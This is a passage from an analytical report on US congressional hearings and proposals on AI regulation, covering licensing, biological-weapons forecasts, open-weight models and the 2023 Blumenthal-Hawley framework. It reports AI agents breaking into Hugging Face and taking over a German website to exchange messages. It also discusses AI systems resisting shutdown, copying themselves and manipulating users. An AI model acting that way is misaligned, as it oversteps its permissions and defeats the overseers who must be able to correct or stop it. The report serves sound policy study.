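By this stage several senators had spoken in favour of a new agency. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said Congress could not keep up with technology and "absolutely" had to have an agency. Blumenthal was more cautious. He reminded the witnesses that he had spent most of his career in law enforcement. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but the companies would "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had enough resources, by which he meant scientific expertise as well as money.

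Blumenthal claimed that for every success in government regulation there were five failures, and included the FDA and the IAEA in his criticism. He gave no evidence for the ratio, which was probably not meant as a serious estimate. But the practical worry was sound, because an agency that decides whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs staff who can design the test and understand the result, and AI companies want to hire many of the same people. If the agency cannot compete for them, it may have to accept the company's own account of its model.

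Kennedy had unintentionally illustrated the problem when he asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman replied that he loved his job and offered to recommend other people. A regulator chosen from a list supplied by the largest company it regulates would not look very independent at the outset, although the offer was not improper and might be useful to a senator with no technical staff.

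Blumenthal did not reject a new agency, and said in his closing remarks that the slow pace of Congress might be a reason to have one. He wanted the rules to be effective and enforceable, and said the hearing had raised the hard questions without answering them.

### Whether licensing would protect OpenAI

OpenAI's request for regulation left it open to the obvious suspicion that it wanted rules its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, so a law requiring similar tests would have added little to its costs. A new company might have to hire testers and lawyers before it earned any money. Licensing could also delay that company's product while OpenAI's was already on sale.

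Nobody at the hearing directly accused Altman of seeking regulatory capture. Marcus warned about it in general terms, saying that Congress might appear to act while only keeping out "the little players". Blumenthal said that rules can allow big companies to get bigger. Marcus also vouched for Altman's sincerity about the risks, which he said was more obvious in person than on television.

Altman mainly argued that the strictest rules should apply to OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He told Ossoff that start-ups, individual researchers and the makers of less capable open-source models should have a different framework. He did not want to exempt them from all rules, because a smaller model could still cause great harm. But he said regulators should not impose a burden that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not.

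This is a good answer for a small company that intends to stay well below the threshold. It is less helpful to a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because that company would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. An open-weight model would also need one if it became powerful enough to cross the threshold. But Altman had told Hirono that licensing was for future systems, so his proposal would not have created an immediate barrier for competitors or placed much immediate burden on OpenAI.

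Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman said that only a small number could afford to train the most advanced models, and that this had some benefits because the government would have fewer companies to watch. He still wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. He also said that many new businesses were building products on OpenAI's models, which he saw as a way of spreading the benefits. But those businesses are customers who depend on OpenAI for the model, so they do not reduce the concentration that worried Booker.

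Some senators were inclined to trust Altman because OpenAI had a nonprofit parent and he owned no shares in the company. He told Kennedy that his pay was only enough to cover health insurance. This makes personal greed a less likely explanation for his proposal, but OpenAI could still benefit from it.

Hawley was the most sceptical about agencies, which he said usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. He preferred to let people sue. Altman seemed unsure why this needed a new law, since people could already sue companies over harmful technology, but he supported clearer rules. Marcus said lawsuits could take a decade or more and would leave gaps, such as misinformation spread across billions of separate messages. Hawley answered that the threat of a very large lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before any case reaches court. Blumenthal partly agreed, linking private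 lawsuits to a legal duty of care, an idea he was already using in the Kids Online Safety Act.

Blumenthal ended the hearing by saying that many industries claim to favour rules but object to every specific one proposed. He thought these witnesses' willingness to take part was "genuine and authentic".

### Altman's testimony in May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its Republican chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, had called the hearing to discuss how the United States could beat China in AI. Cruz opposed European-style regulation and asked how harmful it would be if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman said it "would be disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a notable shift in posture from two years earlier.

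Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman could have rejected a heavy-handed process while still supporting licences for a few very powerful models. But he did not make that distinction, or mention that in 2023 he had named licensing, a form of prior approval, as the first thing he would create if he could write the rules himself.

Altman had also become less enthusiastic about official standards since 2023, when he asked for government safety standards with tests that a model would have to pass. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said "I don't think we need it", though he added that it could be helpful. He wanted companies to work out the standards first, and a government body could then adopt them.

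Altman still supported some regulation. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no. He supported a single "light touch" federal framework, and feared that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would slow companies down. He also told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process, although Hickenlooper had asked only about voluntary evaluations. Altman's objection was to government approval, so Lima-Strong's summary is a little too broad in reporting that he called proposals for companies to vet their systems before release disastrous.

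He said he had changed his view because he had learned more about "how the world works" and become more afraid of policy going too far. His one concrete example was that OpenAI often launched new features later in Europe because of the process required before release. He was also concerned about competition with China, but he had already raised that in 2023, when he told Welch that one danger of a new agency was slowing American industry.

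Much else had changed in two years. More than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI was promoting a $500 billion programme to build data centres. The Trump administration wanted to remove what it saw as barriers to AI. OpenAI now had more to lose from a delay, and the government was more willing to listen to complaints about regulation. The hearing does not show how much these changes influenced Altman, but they are at least as convincing an explanation as his own.

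### OpenAI's position in September 2026

OpenAI changed its position again on 9 September 2026. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company asked Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting for the most advanced systems. It wanted Congress to act before adjourning in December and promised to keep supporting state laws until then.

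The promise about state laws was a considerable change. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that OpenAI had previously opposed states making their own AI rules. The company now backed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them the same day, creating a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. The other two dealt with biological threats and protecting children who use chatbots.

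By 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules, and it attributed its new support for some of the California bills to a recent jump in AI capabilities. It had also had an embarrassing few months. Its AI agents, which are models that can carry out computer tasks with limited supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Agents had also taken over a German website and used it to exchange messages. In 2023 Altman had said that safety tests should look for a model escaping into the outside world.

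Like Altman's original proposal, the new one would base the rules on what models can do and would include standard tests and independent checks. But The Business Times and NDTV mention no request for a licensing agency. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests, meaning that a company would have to evaluate a model before deploying it. If a government agency decided whether the model passed, the gate would be very close to a licence. The requirement would be much weaker if the company or an assessor it had hired decided.

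According to NDTV, critics close to the White House argued that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic wanted rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI replied, much as Altman had in 2023, that the rules should apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and that the government should not use them to restrict open models. The second condition is hard to reconcile with regulation based on capability, because such a rule would also have to cover an open-weight model if it became as dangerous as OpenAI's best system.

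## The July 2023 hearing with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell

Ten weeks after Altman's testimony, on 25 July 2023, Blumenthal called three more witnesses before the subcommittee. All three had signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and had previously worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

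Five senators attended, compared with thirteen in May. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described concern in both parties, but that headline fits Blumenthal better than the two Republicans. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and badly paid contractors in Kenya, Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods, and neither asked about biological weapons. Even so, an observer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, was surprised by how much of the hearing concerned existential risk, meaning threats to humanity as a whole.

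### Blumenthal's opening remarks

In May, Blumenthal had focused mainly on consumer harms and jobs. He opened the July hearing by saying that people in Connecticut and around the country kept telling him AI was "scary". He said he would mention possible benefits, such as curing diseases, but people fixed on the image of an out-of-control machine copying itself and perhaps creating pandemic viruses. He told the witnesses that their written testimony reinforced these nightmares, and he spoke of "potentially even human extinction".

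Blumenthal gave two examples of his own: an AI system programmed to resist being turned off, and one that launched a nuclear response to an attack that had not happened. At the May hearing, the witnesses had needed to lead him to this subject.

Blumenthal was also firmer about a new regulator than he had been in May. He said he had "come to the conclusion" that the country needed one, and that the regulator should fund research into countermeasures as well as enforce rules. He did not much care what Congress called it, provided it had real enforcement power and enough money.

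He then listed the standards on which he thought the two parties were close to agreeing:

- licensing for companies engaged in high-risk AI development
- testing and auditing by independent third parties or, preferably, by the new regulator
- legal limits on some uses of AI in elections and nuclear warfare
- transparency, including watermarks, labels on AI-generated material and access to data for researchers

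Licensing was the main proposal Blumenthal had added since his opening statement in May. He said he wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws", and six weeks later he and Hawley published their framework.

Blumenthal still had his earlier concerns. He again described job losses as potentially one of the worst nightmares, and his first question was about threats to the 2024 election. His office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, begins with election security. Crowell & Moring noted that every senator who spoke mentioned the harm done by social media.

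On elections, Amodei wanted the law to require labels on AI-generated material, in addition to the watermarks companies were developing. Russell worried about disinformation tailored to individuals, which a model could produce "for a million people before lunch". Bengio suggested restricting social media accounts to people who had proved their identity, ideally in person. That would make fake accounts harder to run, but it would also end anonymous posting, and nobody at the hearing raised that objection.

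### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, false information and threats to privacy were already present. Within two to three years, he thought, people might be able to misuse AI for large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Later, highly autonomous systems might become hard to control. He asked the senators to concentrate on the middle period. He thought the distant risks were too abstract for lawmakers to approach directly, and that dealing with the nearer ones would be good practice.

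Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help someone misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and Amodei told the senators that this was one of the things keeping the public safe. He reported that existing models could fill in some of the harder steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". If AI kept improving at the same pace, he said, there was a substantial risk that it would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, unless companies and governments put suitable safeguards in place. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

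Amodei described the results only in broad terms and offered senators a private briefing. This was sensible, because the details might have helped an attacker, but it left the public with little to check. He did not say how many steps the models could fill in, how often they were right, or how much better a person did with a model than with a search engine. The study also seems to have tested knowledge rather than laboratory skill, and someone who has read a correct description of a procedure may still fail to carry it out.

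Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, cited an experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one hour, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. The result was alarming, but Russell describes no comparison group of students without chatbots, and the students did not try to make anything.

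The forecast also depended on general progress in AI translating into skill in biology. Amodei said that an AI system's power was roughly the number of chips used to train it multiplied by their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that speed was doubling every one to two years, and that efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates give growth of about six- to twentyfold a year, or roughly 30-fold to 8,000-fold over two to three years. These estimates were a good reason to expect much better models, but the range is very wide, and Amodei did not show how large an increase would make an unreliable biology assistant reliable.

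Blumenthal made the forecast of severe biological dangers sound more certain than it was. He said in his opening remarks that several witnesses had put the most severe dangers two years away, and that the time might be shorter. Amodei had said two to three years, and that the risk depended on what people did about it. At the end of the hearing, though, Amodei gave the senators target dates of 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". He said that without restraints by then, "we're going to have a really bad time".

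### What Amodei wanted Congress to do

Amodei first asked Congress to protect the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the finished models on a company's computers. He wanted strict cybersecurity standards for companies like his own, because a thief who copied a model would avoid the safeguards its developer had added.

Hawley asked whether the United States should limit or ban components made in China. Amodei said he did not know much about that and was more concerned about American technology ending up in the wrong places. They agreed that it was dangerous to depend on Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Amodei thought moving production to the United States would take five to seven years. By his forecast, the new factories would come too late to help with the first biological dangers, so cybersecurity and control over where chips went were more urgent.

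His second recommendation was to require new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release, starting with tests for national security risks in areas such as biology. The companies had just promised the White House that they would do some testing, but Amodei wanted a law that set standards and made companies meet them. He did not ask for a licence by name, though tests judged by a government body would have worked much like one. Amodei acknowledged that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

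Amodei's third recommendation was to fund measurement. He said it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing the model widely, which is what creates the risk. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the testing. When Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Amodei replied that without good measurement the whole regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp". He did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or gave more authority to an existing one, as long as it acted quickly.

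Blumenthal asked who would do the testing and whether a law should set their qualifications. He contrasted Anthropic's biosecurity experts with the graduate students he believed another company had used. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he warned against writing the details into law, because a test that looks reliable may later prove to miss something. He compared AI in 2023 with aviation a few years after the first flights, when engineers were still learning what made planes crash.

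### The forecast after three years

Amodei's timeframe of two to three years ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In July 2025, OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that the system had reached that level, but it gave the rating and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The decision showed that a leading developer could no longer comfortably rule out the danger Amodei had described, though not that a novice could use the system to make a weapon.

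Hong and colleagues published the best test of that question in February 2026, a randomised trial of novices working in a laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those who had only the internet, so the models did not measurably help people complete the whole sequence. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Amodei's forecast, in which AI would by 2025 supply everything a non-expert lacked. It also supports the view that a lack of practical laboratory skill is a separate barrier from a lack of knowledge.

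But very few people in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, the beginning of Amodei's period, so it does not show how much the models of 2026 would help novices. It does not measure the benefit to someone who already has laboratory training and might need only the missing knowledge.

Anthropic's assessment in June 2026 was more worrying. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and safety tests, the company said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The first finding fits the direction of Amodei's forecast, but his main fear was that AI would give dangerous abilities to people who could not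 hire specialists, which well-resourced groups can already do. The second finding does not settle whether that fear was justified, because an attacker could do enormous damage with a known pathogen. Both findings are also Anthropic's assessments of its own product.

This evidence supports Amodei's claim that AI would become much more useful for dangerous biology, but not his claim that it might fill in every missing piece for non-experts by mid-2026. He predicted a substantial risk, and only if safeguards were lacking, so even a clear negative result would not quite have proved him wrong. The warning was reasonable for a senator deciding in 2023 whether to legislate, but it was a weaker basis for predicting when the danger would arrive.

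### Bengio on what makes an AI system dangerous

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, was less definite about timing. He thought AI might match or exceed human ability on most intellectual tasks in a few years or a couple of decades. The shorter period worried him because governments would probably need longer than that to prepare. To help senators think about where a government could intervene, he named four conditions that affect how much harm an AI system can do and suggested measures to address them.

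| Condition | What Bengio meant | A measure he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or alter a powerful system, and under what rules | Licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems |
| Misalignment | How far the system's behaviour departs from what people intend | Independent audits, and bans on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
| Intellectual power | How well the system understands the world and makes plans | Registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
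| Scope of actions | What the system can affect, directly or through people | Limits on its ability to act through the internet or specialised tools |

He illustrates the last condition with two systems, one controlling powerful weapons and the other a building's heating. The first can do far more damage even if both are equally intelligent. A government could therefore reduce the danger by restricting what a system is connected to, without solving the harder problem of making it behave well.

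These conditions can affect one another, though. Bengio described how an AI system could order DNA from biotechnology companies and hire people who did not realise they were helping to make a pathogen. A system clever enough to do that would reach much further than its official connections suggested, so its scope of action would become harder to limit as its intellectual power grew.

Bengio explained misalignment by comparing an AI system's goal to a contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so a contractor can follow the wording and still defeat its purpose. Similarly, a developer cannot list every outcome it wants a system to avoid. His most serious worry was that a system might treat staying switched on as necessary for completing its task, and resist being turned off. He said people tend to fix loopholes only after someone has exploited them, but with a superhuman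 system, a single exploited loophole might be disastrous.

Some of Bengio's proposals were drastic. He wanted strict requirements or bans on very advanced systems built with methods that might produce unintended goals, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. His example was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. But Russell testified that OpenAI had used a form of reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT less likely to give racist answers or help with biological weapons. A broad ban could have stopped developers using one of their main safety methods, so Congress would have had to define the dangerous kind of reinforcement learning carefully.

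Bengio also told Blumenthal that, by his calculations, good regulation could make a "rogue AI" perhaps 100 times less likely. He did not explain the calculation, and the figure is best read as a rough guess at how much regulation would help. He was more certain that regulation would not eliminate the risk, because some people would break the rules.

That is why he wanted research on countermeasures to protect the public from rogue AI systems and from criminals using AI. He proposed a network of secure laboratories in several countries, under international oversight and preferably run by independent non-profit organisations. He did not want companies to lead this work, since they would have to balance it against making money. He also did not want to rely on one government. He said a democratic country might later stop being democratic, and nobody should then depend on it alone for defence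 against superhuman AI.

Bengio suggested beginning with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, or the G7 group of large economies. The laboratories would keep some of their research secret. But basic safety rules would have to apply everywhere, including in China, because a developer could otherwise move to a country without them. He wanted a worldwide treaty to establish these rules, and a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He told the senators that a single American regulator would help the country present a unified position in such negotiations.

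### Russell on objectives and removal from the market

Russell's main concern was that developers do not know how to give a powerful machine a safe objective. He called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. His modern example was social media, where companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks. Russell told the senators that the algorithms did this by manipulating users and polarising society. He presented this as fact, but it was still a hypothesis, because he acknowledged in writing that the companies' secrecy had prevented researchers from testing it with large experiments.

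Russell thought the problem was worse for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, because nobody knows what their objectives are. Developers train these models to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, to sell things or to win someone's affection. Russell argued that a model may pick up such goals from that writing. He pointed to a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept urging a journalist to leave his wife. He suggested that something the journalist wrote had activated a goal the model had learned from human courtship.

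This explanation is plausible, but the conversation does not prove it. The model may have continued a romantic exchange as such exchanges often continue, without any goal that would affect its behaviour elsewhere. Russell said only that models may have such goals. This uncertainty is a problem for regulators, because an inspector cannot check objectives that neither the inspector nor the developer can identify.

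Russell argued that nobody could yet write a safety rule that would ban only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. He proposed that Congress instead name plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists make biological weapons or defaming real people. A company would have to withdraw any system that did these things, and might also pay a fine. He told the subcommittee that the system should stay off the market until the company could show that it would never do them again.

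Russell argued that if a company could lose its product over one forbidden act, it would have a strong reason to learn how its own systems worked. The penalty was partly meant to change what companies spent money on. He told the hearing that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build artificial general intelligence. The figure he gave in writing was lower, $20 billion over the first three months of 2023, but either amount was far larger than any likely public budget for safety.

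Taken literally, though, the proposal would have removed almost every leading chatbot from sale. Russell's testimony includes several cases in which ChatGPT invented accusations against real people, and he said no developer understood its models well enough to guarantee that this would never happen again. He told the senators that developers might say preventing such behaviour was too difficult, but added, "This is no excuse." Congress would have found it easier to pass a rule limited to self-copying, hacking and weapons, where even one failure could be very serious.

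Russell also wanted a kill switch, which a developer would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. But by then, switching off the original might not stop the copies. He therefore suggested that computers should run a program only after verifying that it was safe. A criminal would then have to build separate hardware, at a cost of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The change would be ambitious because it would affect ordinary software on computers worldwide.

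Russell supported licensing developers and registering their systems, and did not think either had to be a heavy burden. He wrote that American restaurants need about ten kinds of permit, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a health inspector knows how to tell whether a kitchen is clean, while an AI licensing body would have to rely on tests that all three witnesses considered immature. Russell still regarded a new agency as unavoidable, because he expected AI to eventually produce most of the country's economic output and could not imagine such an industry without an overall regulator.

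### Countermeasures and enforcement

In his second round of questions, Blumenthal said that "superhuman AI" meant, to him, a system that could decide on its own to develop a pandemic virus, interfere in a presidential election or poison Washington's water supply. He asked whether people could develop countermeasures to such threats, and whether the new regulator should do that work.

Blumenthal had treated two different dangers as one. Amodei's forecast was about people using AI to make biological weapons, who would still decide whether to attack, while Blumenthal was describing a loss of control, in which the AI system made the decision. He also said that all three witnesses thought superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Amodei replied that truly autonomous models would probably take longer than the biological risks, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio repeated that superhuman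 AI might take decades. Russell had written that more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough, and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed.

The distinction affects which countermeasures would help. Better screening of DNA orders could help against a human attacker and perhaps against an AI system acting alone. Vetting employees or licensing users would help much less against a system that nobody had told to cause harm. The witnesses all supported research, but nobody named a countermeasure that was ready to use. Russell agreed that the regulator should be able to fund and coordinate the research.

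Blumenthal was more specific on familiar consumer issues. He liked the idea of recalls, but said that as attorney general he had often seen consumers ignore them. He said the AI industry needed "a cop on the beat", and that the regulator should also pay for the equivalent of seat belts and air bags. An AI recall would be easier than a car recall in one respect, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off without any action by customers.

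He also asked about "safety brakes", Microsoft's name for a way to shut down a system that was getting out of control. Amodei supported them as a backup to testing. He expected that at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, a model would pass its safety tests and then turn out to be dangerous. Blumenthal then proposed that AI companies report serious failures, as airlines report accidents. He pointed out that a company could discover an alarming incident and tell nobody. All three witnesses nodded. Reporting would not stop the first accident, but it could help other companies avoid the same one. Russell noted that a regulator could not order a recall until it learned of the problem.

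Blumenthal again wanted people to be able to sue for themselves, as a guard against regulatory capture. He said agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and that AI was too important to let this happen. He had just reminded the witnesses that they were not lawyers, but they nodded at this point too.

### Open-weight models and the letter to Meta

Blumenthal's last main question was about models that anyone can download and change. In June, he and Hawley had written to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta had offered the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and soon afterwards somebody posted a copy online. The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA, and what it had done to prevent abuse.

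At the hearing, Blumenthal said Meta had put out the first version of LLaMA "with not much consideration of risk". He thought the second version had better safety documentation, but suspected that business interests were driving the company's decisions. Stricter control over who received the first version might have prevented its leak. But Meta had published LLaMA 2 deliberately, a week before the hearing, and only a rule about publication itself would have affected that release.

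Blumenthal recognised that open models were useful for research, but he also knew that people had adapted Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of people without their consent. Bengio had explained earlier that training a large model might cost $100 million, but once its developer had published it, someone else could adapt it for a harmful purpose at a tiny fraction of that cost.

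Bengio had supported open-source software throughout his career and still thought most of it harmless. He wanted the government to define which models were dangerous, update the definition as the technology changed, and require a careful evaluation before any release. He quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Blumenthal thought the comparison was apt. But it gave too little weight to the benefits of openness, because an AI model, unlike a bomb, has everyday uses and may help a student or a hospital as well as a fraudster.

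Amodei said the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks, and that smaller ones might well do more good than harm. He was worried about much larger models in the next two to three years. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block a user or change the model's behavior. Once it publishes the model, it can't do any of this with other people's copies. He challenged supporters of open release to find safeguards that users could not easily remove.

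Russell wanted investigators to be able to trace harmful material back to the model that produced it. He also thought publishers of open models might have to share legal responsibility for misuse. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets, he said, a warning label would not excuse the company when a customer built a bomb. Nobody on the panel argued the other side, although many researchers and smaller companies strongly opposed restrictions on open models. Russell's plan for removing dangerous systems from the market would also be of limited use for open models, because Meta could stop offering LLaMA but could not take back the copies people had already downloaded.

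## What the September 2023 framework says

Six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley set out their proposals on one page of about 500 words. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and proposals, dates the page to 7 September and lists it as proposed but not enacted. Blumenthal called the framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections", according to Inside Privacy.

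The page has five headings: licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Extinction, biological weapons and loss of control took up much of the July hearing but do not appear under any heading.

### Licensing

Under the first pillar, Congress would create an independent oversight body to run a licensing regime. In the copy published by Senator Blumenthal's office, the regime covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. People worry about general-purpose models because of the range of things they can do, but even a system that only recognizes faces could lead the police to arrest the wrong person.

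To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain four programmes. The senators did not define them, but the terms usually mean something like this:

- risk management: working out what could go wrong with a model and how to prevent it
- pre-deployment testing: checking the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release
- data governance: controlling what data the company uses, where it comes from and who can see it
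- adverse incident reporting: telling the regulator about serious failures

The oversight body could audit companies that apply for licences. It would also monitor and report on technical progress and AI's effects on the economy, including jobs. Job losses had been Blumenthal's biggest worry in May, but the framework proposes nothing beyond these reports to address them.

The senators proposed only "considering" whether state attorneys general should be able to enforce the law alongside the new oversight body. Their hesitation is surprising, given that both had been state attorneys general. The wording is also odd because it has the oversight body consider a question that Congress would normally settle in the law itself. Baker Botts, a law firm, left out the hesitation and described shared enforcement as part of the plan.

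Finally, the body's staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules. The senators wanted to prevent regulatory capture and the "revolving door", in which people move between a regulator and the companies it oversees. They did not say whether officials could own shares in an AI company or how long they would have to wait before joining one. Very strict rules could make it harder to recruit the technical experts Blumenthal wanted.

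### The other four pillars

The second pillar would make AI companies liable when their models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other "cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court will recognise. The oversight body could act against the company, and injured people could sue. The senators left open the hard question of which harms courts should recognise. They also did not decide whether a company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, would be liable automatically or only if it was careless, or whether the developer or the business offering the chatbot should pay.

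Blumenthal and Hawley wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 "does not apply to A.I.", which they had already proposed in a separate bill. This wording could cover much more than chatbots. Social networks use AI to rank and recommend users' posts, so a court that read it literally might remove much of their protection too. The senators might have welcomed that, but a bill would need to make the intention clear.

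The same pillar would directly prohibit nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference. The senators described all three as harms already emerging.

The national security pillar, which is one sentence long, calls for export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, so limits on models would be the larger change. A company cannot stop people in China from downloading a model it has published, so a strict ban on transferring advanced models would also prevent companies from publishing them openly. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about open-weight models in June, but their framework does not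 mention them.

The framework's transparency provisions would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, partly through "simple, comprehendible disclosures" much like the nutrition labels Blumenthal had suggested in May. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means.

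Independent researchers would also get the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. Lenhart (2023) noted in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* that researcher-access bills in the previous Congress had all concerned social media, and said she was "really excited to see that text". The senators did not specify whether researchers could see the training data itself, which Marcus had said outsiders needed.

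The oversight body would also keep a public database of models, including significant incidents and failures that cause harm. This would work well for a lending system that discriminates against some applicants. However, a detailed report on a model that produced instructions for making a pathogen might help someone else make one. Amodei had offered to brief senators privately for much the same reason, but the framework has no exception for dangerous information.

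The last pillar requires companies that use AI in high-risk or consequential situations to install "safety brakes". The senators gave two examples from consumer protection: telling people when AI is making a decision about them, and letting them ask a human to review it. At the September hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the term for an emergency shutdown and compared safety brakes to a building's circuit breakers, as Crowell & Moring reported. The framework's wording allows a shutdown mechanism but does not require one.

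The framework would also give consumers control over how AI systems use their personal data and set "strict limits" on generative AI involving children. The senators did not say what the limits were or what ages they would cover.

### Registration or a licence

Because the first pillar uses both "licensing" and "register", lawyers summarised it differently. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) described a duty to register, while Crowell & Moring thought companies would register and then "pursue a license". The second reading fits the text better, because there is little point in setting conditions for a licence if the regulator cannot refuse one. Blumenthal also spoke of licensing when he explained the framework at the next hearing, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating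 Artificial Intelligence*.

Even so, the text does not forbid companies to act without a licence, as a licensing law must. Hawley had come closer to this on his own on 7 June, when he released five principles that included requiring companies working on generative AI to obtain a licence (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, 2023).

The framework also leaves unclear whether the licence would belong to the company or to the model. Smith's explanation at the September hearing shows how easily people confuse the two. "You can't drive a car until you get a license," he said, as quoted by Quartz, adding that a company could not make its model available until it had passed "through that gate". A driving licence belongs to a person, who can then drive any ordinary car, whereas approving each model before release is more like inspecting every new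 car design. A company licence would be cheaper to run and would burden developers less, but it might not let the regulator stop one dangerous model from an otherwise responsible company.

The senators named no penalty and no grounds for taking a licence away. Witnesses at the May hearing had discussed an agency that could revoke licences as well as issue them, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. A bill that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham had introduced in July 2023 was much clearer about revocation. According to Lenhart, it would create an office to license the largest online platforms and require their executives to certify every year that they were obeying its rules on transparency, data protection, competition and national security. A platform that failed to do so could lose its licence.

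The framework has no budget either, which is strange because Blumenthal had stressed at both earlier hearings that a regulator would need enough resources.

The framework is a one-page statement of principles, so it leaves out details. Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated it to invite comments. The loose wording may also have helped them agree, given Hawley's distrust of agencies. But what kind of law this would be depends on some of the missing details. If the regulator could not refuse or revoke licenses, the scheme would in effect be a registration system.

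### One developer's path through the scheme

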